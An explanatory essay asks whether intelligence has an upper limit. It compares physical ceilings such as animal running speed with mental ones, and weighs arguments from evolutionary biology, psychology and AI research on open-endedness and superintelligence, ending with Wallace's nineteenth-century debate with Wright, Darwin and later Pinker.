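# Does Intelligence Have a Ceiling? The Evolution of Intelligence and the Future of Human and Post-Human Minds

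## The argument and the terms it needs

Sprinting and reasoning both rely on abilities that humans inherited from their ancestors, but the two seem to differ in how far they could improve. A sprinter's speed is limited by how quickly muscle fibres contract, how much load tendons can bear, and how long each foot touches the ground, which is about a tenth of a second per stride. Training and better shoes eventually bring diminishing gains. Reasoning has physical limits too, because brains tire and forget. Yet people can prove theorems and design aircraft with the same kind of brain that their ancestors used to track animals and settle quarrels, and nobody has shown at what level further improvement in reasoning would become impossible. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about why human intelligence reached the level it did and whether any mind could go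 well beyond it.

The case that they could consists of four premises and a conclusion, which is itself a premise for any forecast about future minds:

1. Physical capacities such as speed and strength meet ceilings, which the body's materials and the task itself impose.
2. Intelligence solves problems other than those for which natural selection favoured it.
3. Costs and history set the human level of intelligence; no limit on minds in general did.
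4. The processes that raised intelligence to that level can continue, or substitutes can take their place.
5. The human level is therefore unlikely to be the top.

This argument is reconstructed from the work of several authors, most of whom doubt or ignore some part of it. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, clearly stated one part: selection built the brain for some complex set of functions, but so intricate a structure can also work in countless ways unrelated to why it was built. They drew no conclusion about minds above the human level. The idea that something else could take over from natural selection goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any person at all such activities could design a still better machine. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel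 (2026), who quote Good in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, which arguments like his often rely on.

Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018), a post on a personal blog, states the conclusion outright, arguing that humans have roughly the least intelligence with which a species can build a technological civilisation. One reason to think so is that if civilisation follows quickly, by evolutionary standards, once a species is clever enough for it, the first species to get there will be only just clever enough. That would put humans near the bottom of the range of civilisation-building minds, but it doesn't show how far up the range extends.

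In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), Miles argues that the evolution of intelligence cannot continue and that no higher intelligence can evolve. In his account, language and shared concepts let human groups grow from about a hundred relatives to many thousands of strangers. Once culture held these groups together, natural selection had nothing left to act on, so he concludes that no evolved species anywhere can become smarter than humans. Even if Miles is right that selection has stopped raising intelligence, this does not show that intelligence has a limit, and his argument leaves open whether deliberate engineering could raise it further.

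A physical objection bears more directly on the claim that no limit on minds set the human level of intelligence. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes work on the link between information, noise and energy in nerve cells, and raises the possibility that more neurons, or faster ones, would soon run into the laws of thermodynamics. Such a limit would apply to brains made of neurons, but extending it to anything else would need a separate argument. EarthSky, a science news site, reports a milder view from psychologists who looked to evolution to explain the limits of thought. They think any gain in thinking ability is likely to bring problems. Problems of this kind are part of the argument's explanation for the human level, but they also make the next step up harder.

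### Selection, fitness, adaptation, exaptation

Natural selection occurs when living things vary, pass their variations on to their offspring, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. It works without foresight. William Calvin, a neurobiologist, uses a lawn as his example in Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. Bluegrass and crabgrass compete for the same backyard, and how often the owner mows, waters, fertilises and tramples it determines which spreads.

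Fitness is how many offspring the bearer of a trait can expect to leave in a given environment, compared with the bearers of rival traits. It differs from health and cleverness, and it changes with the environment. Freezing at a sign of danger raises a squirrel's fitness in the wild because it helps the squirrel avoid predators that react to movement. The same habit lowers its fitness near roads because, as the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?*, the squirrel also freezes in front of cars.

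An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors survive and reproduce. Sterelny and Griffiths's *Sex and Death* (1999) gives the example of people blinking when something flies at their faces, a reflex that exists because it protected their ancestors' eyes. Because the definition depends on a trait's history, a trait can remain an adaptation after it has stopped being useful. *Adaptation*, a chapter in a Cambridge Companion edited by David Hull and Michael Ruse, gives the philosopher Elliott Sober's formal definition from 1984: a trait A is an adaptation for a task T in a population if and only if A became prevalent there because of selection for A, and A's selective advantage came from helping to perform T. A trait that spread by chance or as a side effect of another trait is therefore not an adaptation, however useful it may be today.

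Exaptation is a use of a trait other than the one for which selection favoured it. Gould and Vrba, who coined the word, applied it to the trait itself. They took one of their examples from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull meet at open seams, called sutures, which help the head through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles also have sutures, though they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin therefore inferred that sutures arose from the way skulls grow, rather than through selection for easier birth, and that mammals later took advantage of them.

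Once a trait has a new use, selection can begin to reshape it for that use, so most complex traits end up as mixtures of adaptation and exaptation. Gould and Vrba illustrated this with a scenario for feathers, though they did not claim it was correct. In it, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped them catch insects, and these larger feathers made flight possible, after which selection refined them for flying. Some biologists think the term "exaptation" is unhelpful. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* argues that a penguin's flipper is an older structure that selection modified for swimming, and that "adaptation" covers it. This objection is fair where selection has had time to rework the trait, but it is much weaker for uses only a few thousand years old, such as reading. The claim that intelligence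 can do more than it evolved to do rests on recent uses of this kind.

### What "intelligence" means

For this argument, intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of situation. Most working definitions are close to this. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition, which lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience, and expressly distinguishes them from skill at taking tests. Calvin emphasizes versatility with novel problems.

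Test scores measure something narrower. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Psychologists use these correlations to calculate a single factor, *g*, which according to Burkart and colleagues typically explains around 40 per cent of the variance in performance. Narrower groups of abilities and the peculiarities of single tasks account for the rest. *g* predicts school achievement, job performance and even health better than specific abilities do on their own. But it describes how people differ from one another. If everyone learned to speak equally well, speech would contribute nothing to *g*, even though it may be the most remarkable thing human minds do.

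An IQ score is relative in the same way, because testers set the population's average at 100. Miles predicts that intelligent aliens will have an average IQ of about 100, like people. The aliens would average 100 on any test calibrated on them, regardless of their ability.

Outside the human species, test scores may not track ability at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this establishes general intelligence at the human level. Skill at such puzzles may accompany wider competence in people, but it need not in a mind built differently. They take a mind to be generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. They argue that no single number could express this, because there are too many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them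 would be arbitrary. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or dodge softballs while hovering in the air, for example, and would presumably rank low on a list of tasks drawn up by dolphins.

### One adaptation or several

By Sober's definition, intelligence is an adaptation only if it spread because it helped its bearers perform some task, but it is hard to say which task. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby turned this difficulty into a paradox, which Koenigshofer (2017) takes up in *General Intelligence*. Selection can shape a trait only if the same kind of problem recurs generation after generation. General intelligence, however, seems to be for exploiting situations that occur once, so it is unclear how selection could have built it.

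Tooby and Cosmides compared the mind to a confederation of hundreds or thousands of dedicated computers, each evolved for a recurring problem. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* (2022) sets out two arguments for this view, known as massive modularity. The first, from the anthropologist Donald Symons, is that there is no general problem solver because all problems are particular. The second is that a mechanism with no built-in guidance would have to evaluate every conceivable action before choosing one, which would paralyse its owner. Both are arguments against a mind that uses only general reasoning, a view few people defend. They are weaker against a mind that has some general processes among its specialised ones, a possibility Cosmides and Tooby allowed for. According to Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, they used the term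 "improvisational intelligence" for the reasoning people use when no dedicated module fits.

General processes do exist in other animals. *Darwin in Mind* (2011) cites the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a formula in which an animal revises an expectation in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what happened. The same rule fits experiments on foraging honeybees, on goldfish learning to avoid something unpleasant, and on human inference. It also suggests a way out of the paradox. Every generation meets surprises, even if no particular surprise recurs, so selection can favour a good way of learning from them. Koenigshofer's own solution is similar. He proposes that general intelligence is an adaptation to abstract relations that stay constant while the situations around them change. Cause and effect seems an obvious example.

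It is harder to settle whether these general processes are one thing. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports that species which rank high on one cognitive measure, such as innovation or tool use, can rank high on others too, and infers that the abilities may have evolved together. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (2017), Shuker, Barrett and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from such patterns, because they consider general intelligence a statistical abstraction, not a trait. Desmond and Haslam go further and see "intelligence" as a label that people apply to a collection of independent traits that arose at different times and helped their ancestors thrive.

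A mixture of two kinds of skill best fits the evidence, as Burkart and colleagues propose. Some skills develop automatically with fixed content, while others come from learning and practice but look just as specialised in adults. On that view, selection favoured several components of intelligence, including some general ones, and calling intelligence as a whole an adaptation for any one task is imprecise. A strict demonstration of such an adaptation is a long way off in any case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a protocol by Steven Orzack and Sober that compares a model in which selection acts alone with one that adds chance and genetic or developmental constraints. After an extensive literature search, they found only four analyses, of any trait, that contained the measurements they required.

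What the argument can claim depends on whether intelligence is a single adaptation or a bundle. If it were a single adaptation, selection would have raised one quantity, and one could ask what stopped the rise. If it is a bundle, each component has its own history and may have its own ceiling. Working memory could be close to the best that a brain can manage while planning is far from it. "Above the human level" would then be less simple to define, but it would still have a meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition calls for a comparison in each domain, with no common scale. The conclusion that the human level is unlikely to be the top can be read in the same way.

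### The human lineage in dates

The components did not arrive together. Desmond and Haslam put the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees at some 7 million years ago, and think that it already used tools and probably had a good grasp of physical cause and effect. Sharp stone tools appear in their chronology around 3.4 million years ago, in the time of small-brained australopiths such as the famous skeleton Lucy. *Homo erectus* follows from 1.8 million years ago, with hunting and hand-axes. Some form of speech began between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, a range wide enough to show how little evidence speech leaves behind. (Why the brain grew over this period is a separate dispute.)

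Calvin dates the first people who looked modern to 200,000 years ago, but fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco have since moved the earliest known *Homo sapiens* back to about 300,000 years ago. He also describes a "creative explosion" around 50,000 years ago, when people began to behave like modern humans. Desmond and Haslam trace beads, tally sticks and other symbolic media to a much earlier ancestor, which makes the change look slower. Farming began between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and writing began in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago.

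Writing is about five thousand years old, or roughly two hundred generations, and for most of that time only a small minority could read. Natural selection therefore cannot have favoured people for their skill at algebra while the human brain was evolving. This troubled Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin.

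## What it would mean for a trait to have no fixed ceiling

Wallace asked why people have abilities that their ancestors could not have used. How far those abilities could go is a separate question. The claim that they have no fixed ceiling can mean several things, some of which are plainly false.

A task ceiling is the best result a task allows, such as full marks in a spelling test. A design ceiling is the best result that a given kind of body or brain can reach, however hard its owner trains. A selection optimum is the value of a trait at which a further increase would reduce reproductive success as much as it would raise it. Natural selection stops increasing the trait at that point, even if the body could do better. A wild horse that already outruns wolves gains little from extra speed, which may require thinner legs that break more easily. Similar trade-offs may have limited the human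 brain.

Intelligence can improve in range, which is the set of problems a mind can solve at all, and in level, which is how well and how fast it solves them. A pocket calculator has a very high level at arithmetic and almost no range beyond it. Even when range is complete, level can still improve a great deal. In theory, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given unlimited memory and time. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kelly (2017) points out that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that in the real world a late answer can be fatal.

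### Top speed across species

Larger animals run faster, up to a point. Biologists often describe the trend with a power law, in which top speed is proportional to body mass raised to some fixed power. This curve never turns downwards, so it gives absurdly high speeds for the heaviest animals. In *Why a cheetah is faster than an elephant*, a biologist recalls using a power law that gave elephants a top speed of 600 km/h.

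That mistake led to Hirt, Jetz and colleagues (2017), in *A general scaling law*, who proposed a reason for the curve to bend. A sprinting animal approaches its theoretical top speed gradually, and a heavy one takes longer because muscle force grows more slowly than body mass. The sprint runs on energy stored in fast-twitch muscle fibres, which soon runs out. Small and middle-sized animals get close to their theoretical top speed before then, but the largest do not. For running animals, with speed v in km/h and body mass M in kilograms, the fitted formula is

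v = 25.5 × M^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × M^−0.6))

The part before the bracket is the power law, and the bracket is the fraction of the power-law speed that the animal reaches. For an African elephant of 6,000 kg, the power law alone gives about 245 km/h. The bracket is 0.11, which lowers the prediction to 27 km/h. The measured speeds for elephants of that weight are 34 and 35 km/h. The curve peaks at about 63 km/h, at a body mass of about 90 kg. Hirt and colleagues fitted formulas of this form to 474 species of runners, fliers and swimmers, from mites to whales, and body mass and mode of movement accounted for almost 90 per cent of the variation in speed.

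The curve fits the data better than the proposed mechanism explains its shape. It bends only if the exponent inside the bracket is negative. That exponent combines how quickly an animal accelerates with how long its stored energy lasts, and the muscle measurements that Hirt and colleagues cite for these would make it positive. Something else may therefore slow large animals down. Dick and Clemente (2017), in *Where Have All the Giants Gone?*, emphasise mechanical stress, which increases faster with size than the body's capacity to bear it. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* starts from how much work muscle can do and how fast it can shorten. In each of these accounts, the fastest runners are of intermediate size.

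The curve also doesn't set a design ceiling for any one species. It predicts nearly the same top speed for a cheetah and a human, about 63 km/h, because they weigh nearly the same. But in the database behind the curve, cheetahs reach 104 to 120 km/h and humans 39 to 44 km/h, so a different body of about the same weight can be almost three times as fast.

### Racing records

Racing offers a more direct test, because breeders and coaches have tried for generations to increase speed. In *Limits to running speed in dogs, horses and humans* (2008), the biologist Mark Denny applied three statistical models to race results for greyhounds, thoroughbreds and elite human athletes. He could define a limit for each, and existing records were already close to it. According to Live Science's *Kentucky Derby Horses More Fragile, But Not Faster*, winning times in the American Triple Crown races stopped improving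 in 1949 at the Kentucky Derby, 1971 at the Preakness and 1973 at the Belmont. Denny put the limit for thoroughbreds no more than 1 per cent above their present speeds, and suspected that breeders were now producing more fragile horses instead of faster ones.

Denny predicted a limit of 9.48 seconds for the men's 100 metres. The record was 9.69 when his study appeared, and Usain Bolt ran 9.58 the following year. Denny's method estimates a limit from the trend in past records without identifying its cause. He stressed in *100 m World record could go as low as 9.48 s* (2008) that nobody knew which part of physiology held runners back.

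British racehorses are still getting faster. Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, analysed 692,534 performances by 76,960 horses, using pedigrees to separate inherited speed from the effects of training and conditions. Inherited speed was rising at every distance, faster than chance alone could explain, but the gains were tiny. Sprinters gained 0.009 yards per second per year. At that rate, adding one yard per second to their current speed of about 18 would take more than a century. Differences in inherited speed accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation among sprinters, which limits how much breeders can gain by selecting the fastest horses. These results are strong evidence that British racehorses have not yet reached a ceiling, but they are compatible with one not far above current speeds.

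Even a true plateau in speed would be a limit only for the Thoroughbred breed. Thoroughbreds are genetically much less diverse than other horses, and Denny accepts in The Week's *Royal Ascot 2024* (2024) that crossing them with different stock might produce faster animals. Riding technique can matter more than breeding. Dell'Amore, writing for National Geographic, reports that race times improved by up to 7 per cent when British jockeys stopped sitting upright and began to crouch over the horse.

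A rising trend is equally poor evidence that no ceiling exists. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* describes a model that extended the 100-metre records in a straight line, which implied that someone would eventually run the distance in zero seconds. Anyone who extends a rising curve of brain size or test scores can make the same mistake.

### Mental tasks with ceilings, and flight without the old one

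Many mental tasks have ceilings too, which further weakens the contrast between body and mind. In noughts and crosses, correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. A ten-year-old can learn to play perfectly, and no greater mind could beat that child. It could only set better traps for opponents who still make mistakes.

Chess has a task ceiling as well. The rules make every game end, so either one side can force a win or both can force a draw, but nobody knows which. There are more than 10^40 possible positions, and databases of perfect play cover only those with a handful of pieces left on the board. For centuries the best human players could not tell how far below the ceiling they were. Then in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and no human can now compete with the best programs. These programs draw so often against one another from the normal starting position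 that organisers of computer tournaments give them openings that favour one side. This suggests the ceiling may not be very far above the programs, even though it is far above people.

The chaotic atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Tiny differences in its starting state grow until two nearly identical days lead to quite different weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in the smallest eddies grow fastest. Each tenfold gain in the precision of measurements therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, whereas it would always add the same number of days if errors doubled at a steady rate. These shrinking gains add up to a finite horizon of a little over two weeks, which a superhuman forecaster could approach but not pass. Intelligent beings can still work around such a limit, as farmers do when they dig irrigation channels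 because they cannot know whether it will rain next month.

The supply of tasks has no such end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Given any program that attempts this and never gives a wrong answer, his method also shows how to find a case that the program cannot decide. Adding the right answer for that case makes a better program, but the new program has an undecided case too, so the process can be repeated forever. The improvements may be worthless in practice, but they show that no best problem-solver of this kind exists. Problem-solving as a whole therefore has no ceiling, although chess and long-range forecasting do. A human brain surely has a ceiling set by its design, and the argument for minds above the human level requires only that some other design has a higher one.

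Aircraft show that a physical trait can escape a design ceiling in this way. The fastest bird in Hirt and colleagues' database, which leaves out vertical flight, reaches 195 km/h, while airliners cruise at about 900 km/h. Kelly notes that flying with a propeller and a rigid wing was unknown in nature. Muscle and feathers limit how fast birds can fly, but flight in general has a much higher ceiling. Aircraft have limits too, and *The fastest animals and vehicles are neither the biggest nor the fastest* extends the study of speed and size to machines. Still, the premise that physical capacities meet ceilings is true only for a fixed kind of body.

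### A trait that designs its own extensions

People invented aircraft by thinking, and they have used the same ability to improve thought itself, with writing, algebra and computers. The main difference between speed and intelligence seems to be that a better thinker may be better at designing aids to thought, whereas a faster runner is no better at designing legs.

The difference between intelligence and physical traits is easy to overstate, because tools extend both. An aircraft lets a person fly faster than any bird without changing the person's arms, and a calculator likewise leaves its user's brain unchanged. Counting tools as part of the person therefore raises the limits on both traits, while excluding them leaves the brain as confined as the body. Intelligence differs from physical traits in that it produces the tools that extend both.

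A process that improves itself can still have a ceiling. If each generation of thinking aids makes the next one possible but adds only half as much as the last, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. They continue forever, but their total never reaches 2. If each generation adds as much as the one before, the total has no limit. Knowing that a mind can design new thinking aids is not enough to determine which pattern holds.

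The science fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that the process works at all. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, quotes Chiang's observation that people with IQs of 130 or 160 have never been able to raise the intelligence of people who score between 70 and 100, which ought to be easier. Hoel doesn't accept the argument, and it overlooks that people have mostly extended thought outside the skull. But Chiang is right that clever people have not yet worked out how to rebuild a brain. Kelly adds that the need for experiments would slow the process, because experiments take time. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. That may be too strong, because a better theorist can often get more out of old data, but designers still have to test what they design.

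### Open-endedness

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a related idea, open-endedness, which people can easily mistake for the absence of a ceiling. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give it a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be machines, strategies or proofs. An observer studies the early ones and tries to predict the later ones. Let L(t, T) be the error the observer should expect in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if its artifacts meet two conditions:

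- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that L(t, T′) > L(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict lies further on.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T). Seeing more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows only random static fails the test for novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the static and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of noise, each may be surprising, but the series is no longer learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a series is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and an alien expert might find nothing new in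 it.

Open-endedness thus concerns whether an observer can keep learning from a system, while a ceiling limits how good its results can get. A system can therefore be open-ended and still have a ceiling, or lack a ceiling without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended for human observers. In training it kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could study them and improve, but it then found new strategies that beat the experts again. Yet Go is a finite game with a task ceiling, so stronger strategies must eventually run out. A crane that lifted exactly one kilogram more each year, for ever, would have no ceiling, but it would not be open-ended because anyone could predict next year's load.

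The definition includes systems whose novelty is temporary. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept acquiring surprising new abilities for about a month of training before it levelled off, partly because the world had too little left for it to learn. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, and reserve "infinitely open-ended" for one that keeps its novelty on any timescale. Even infinite open-endedness would not imply unlimited growth, since errors of 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on satisfy the condition for novelty for ever while staying below 2. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. If they are right, open-endedness is necessary for going far beyond the human level, but does not guarantee it.

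### Higher without a single number

Talk of higher and lower levels of intelligence assumes that minds can be compared, and Kelly thinks that on the whole they can't. He invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a blue whale and a squirrel, which no measurement can do. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could, but its other abilities are modest. On Kelly's view, intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He adds that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so each kind of thinking must have a limit, and he asks why humans could not be at that limit. We could be, but the existence of a limit is no reason to expect it at the human level in particular. The speed of light is also a limit, and it is far higher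 than the speed of any animal.

Hoel considers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's proposal to define intelligence as an agent's performance on all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more. He thinks even Einstein would score badly on this scale, since most possible problems are like spotting two matching pixels on a screen. He then appeals to David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, according to which any method that does better than others on one class of problems does worse on the rest, so no method is better than another when averaged over all possible worlds. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. A rule that predicts the third digit will repeat the second is right for four of them, and so is every other rule for predicting the third digit from the first two.

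The theorems count all those worlds equally, but the actual world contains a great deal of regularity, and where digits tend to repeat, the rule that predicts repetition does better. Hoel grants that the mathematics depends on its assumptions, and relies instead on a looser principle, that every improvement makes something else worse. He compares a superintelligence to an organism that survives heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents and also hunts better than a pack of orcas, which one could define but nobody could build. This comparison is a much stronger argument against a mind that is best at everything than against one that is better than people at most things. In later additions to his 2017 essay, Hoel accepts that single systems now do well at many different tasks and expects to see machines with general abilities equivalent to a human's, though he still thinks true superintelligence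 is impossible.

Besides the arbitrary weighting of goals, Chilson and Schwitzgebel have another reason to doubt a single scale. They distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles that of typical humans, from strange intelligence, which combines abilities and failures in patterns people would not expect. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. A single scale would rank the classifier far below us for that mistake, even though nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. They expect machines to surpass people in many respects and to keep falling short in others for as long as the two are built differently.

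People who expect superhuman machines reply that intelligence can have levels without being a single number. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, agrees that intelligence is not one quantity. It adds that animal intelligence isn't one either, but humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

Mathematics has a standard way to make sense of this. Suppose two minds take the same two tests. If one scores 4 and 6 and the other 3 and 5, the first is higher however the tests are weighted. If one scores 5 and 3 and the other 3 and 5, the ranking depends on the weights. Humans do not beat other animals at everything, as the squirrel shows, so in practice "higher" has to mean better at nearly all the tasks that matter for some purpose. Choosing the purpose brings back some of the arbitrariness that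 Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain of, but the comparison still means something. A mind that was better than people at mathematics, engineering, persuasion and planning would be higher on almost any list of tasks that people would draw up, even if it sometimes misidentified simple objects.

Trade-offs between abilities are consistent with this view. A reader's comment below Hoel's essay suggests that there may be a boundary where improving one ability always means weakening another, and that humans could be far inside it. A mind inside the boundary can improve at everything at once. Even a mind on the boundary can exchange abilities it no longer needs for more useful ones. The comment's example is giving up some skill at throwing stones at mammoths to get better at predicting the stock market.

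## Why human minds can do what they were never selected to do

In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that natural selection alone could not have produced the human mind, and that something must have prepared the brain in advance. Few scientists accept that conclusion today, but the abilities that puzzled him still need an explanation.

### Wallace's argument

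Wallace started from a rule that Darwin accepted too. Selection preserves a change only if it helps its bearer at the time, and it improves an organ only as far as competition requires. It cannot prepare an organ for a future use. If people have an organ far better than their way of life demands, something other than selection must have helped to make it. Wallace thought the brain was such an organ, for these reasons:

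1. Brain size is one of the best measures of mental power.
2. Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, have brains nearly as large as those of Europeans, and prehistoric people did too. By his figures, the average brain sizes of apes, foragers and Europeans were in the ratio 10 : 26 : 32.
3. A forager's life demands hardly more thought than an animal's.
4. Foragers therefore have far more brain than they need. One slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough, and selection could have given them no more than that.

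He inferred that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution, much as farmers breed cattle for milk. He saw abstract thought as further evidence for this. He accepted that selection could favour fair and kind treatment within a tribe, because it makes the tribe stronger, but he saw no such use for ideas of number, geometry or infinity.

The third step is racist and false. Wallace claimed that foragers' languages had no words for abstract ideas, that foragers could not plan beyond their simplest needs, and that they hunted with no more ingenuity than a jaguar that drips saliva into a river to attract fish. In fact, foragers plan, teach and reason about their surroundings in great detail, and their languages can express abstract ideas as well as any others. Wallace also ranked peoples by average skull size, partly using collections he admitted were small.

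Foragers need their brains, but not for algebra, which is too recent for natural selection to have favoured skill at it. Yet children from every population can learn algebra, including those whose grandparents were foragers. The ability to learn it must therefore have evolved as a side effect of selection for something else.

### Wright and Darwin reply

The American philosopher Chauncey Wright answered Wallace the same year in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), a review of Wallace's book. Wright shared some of Wallace's prejudices about foragers but argued that Wallace had overlooked language. Even the simplest speech, he wrote, might take more brain power than anything else people do. Animals can let one idea lead to the next, but a speaker must also turn attention back from an idea to its sign and choose that sign on purpose. If this ability accounts for most of the difference between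 an ape's brain and a human's, foragers have little brain power to spare. Wright admitted that nobody knew how much brain power language required, so his reply showed only that Wallace had not proved there was a surplus.

Wright also argued that one useful ability often brings others with it. Many animals use suction, and pumps work on the same principle, but nobody would conclude that animals evolved suction in preparation for pumps. Abstract reasoning could likewise follow from the abilities people need to invent and use ordinary words. This is close to the idea of exaptation, which Gould and Vrba named more than a century later.

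Other animals have unused abilities too. Wallace had argued that the human voice can do much more than foragers' singing requires. Wright replied by citing Wallace's own book, which notes that some birds with little variety of song in the wild learn from other species in captivity and become much better singers.

Darwin replied in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that foragers needed more than a little intelligence, since their weapons, traps, boats and fires had made humans the most dominant animal on earth. Those inventions depended on observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so selection would have favoured all of these. Darwin also agreed with Wright that the early use of language might explain most of the human brain's size. This answers Wallace's claim about foragers' needs, but it doesn't explain how a mind that can build boats can also do algebra.

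### The cognitive niche

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) proposes one hypothesis about why foragers needed so much intelligence and another about how people came to use it for abstract subjects.

In 1987, John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term "cognitive niche" for a way of living by causal reasoning, shared know-how and cooperation. Apart from fruit, almost everything animals eat has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most animals can overcome a new defence only by evolving in turn. People can invent a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within a single lifetime, while the animals and plants they eat can respond only over many generations.

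Pinker's example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. Armadillos live in long burrows several feet underground. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its entrance. They burn crust from old termite nests there, because it gives off heavy smoke, and seal the other entrances with earth when smoke rises from them. Then they put their ears to the ground and dig where they hear the animal move. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

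Such a hunt also depends on cooperation and speech, and Pinker argues that these evolved together with know-how because each makes the others more valuable. Someone who teaches another person to fish keeps the skill, so sharing knowledge means giving up less than sharing fish. But people can only trade knowledge if they have a language to pass it on and are on good enough terms to do so.

Human language is combinatorial: speakers build new messages by rearranging familiar words under the rules of a grammar. Pinker estimates that an English speaker has on average about ten choices of word at each position in a sentence, which allows 10^20 different sentences of twenty words. Saying them all at one per second would take about three trillion years. Foragers benefit from this because they often have to report something nobody has said before, such as which animal went where and who is following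 it. But the same grammar isn't restricted to animals and places, so it works just as well for sentences about prime numbers.

### From moving objects to algebra

Grammar can only rearrange concepts that a speaker already has, and a hunter's concepts seem a poor starting point for algebra. Pinker also hypothesizes that people reuse concrete concepts for abstract subjects, a process he calls metaphorical abstraction. For example, English speakers talk about ownership and colour as if they were places. They say that an inheritance went to Fred and that a traffic light went from green to red, just as they say that a messenger went from Paris to Istanbul.

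This is more than a habit of speech, because the logic carries over along with the words. When a cup moves from a shelf to a table, it is now on the table and was not there before. Likewise, when a house passes from Ann to Ben, Ben now owns it and did not own it before. Anyone who can reason about the cup already has the pattern needed for the house. People also apply the logic of force to causes of every kind. If a push moved the cup, the cup would have stayed where it was without the push. Pinker compares an object's position to the value of a variable, and a force to whatever makes that value change. Much of science consists of reasoning about the values of variables and what changes them.

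He offers several kinds of evidence that people think this way and don't merely repeat old figures of speech. Children invent such metaphors themselves, as when one asked for some reading "behind the dinner", meaning after it. In experiments, simple spatial reasoning interfered with people's thoughts about time and possession. Children also seem to get beyond "one, two, many" by connecting a rough sense of quantity with positions along a line and the order of the counting words.

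Pinker thinks part of Wallace's puzzle is an illusion, because people are not naturally good at abstract thought. Their untrained ideas about motion resemble medieval physics more than Newton's, and most societies in history have had little arithmetic. Children learn to talk without lessons but need years of teaching to learn algebra. We would expect this difference if people learn algebra by adapting abilities that evolved for something else.

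The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne finds the account likely but poorly supported. In *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), published on Why Evolution Is True, he calls metaphorical abstraction untestable. That seems too harsh for the claim about how people think now, which the experiments on space and time do test, but fairer for the claim about evolutionary history, because those experiments cannot show what selection once favoured.

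Pinker suggested testing his account with DNA. If it is right, genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social life should show signs of past selection. Coyne replied that we couldn't tell from such signs why selection favoured the genes. People might have preferred clever partners, for example, even if cleverness didn't help with hunting. A mutation that damages thinking also doesn't show that the normal gene evolved for thinking, because a mutation in a gene that shapes the skull could do the same damage.

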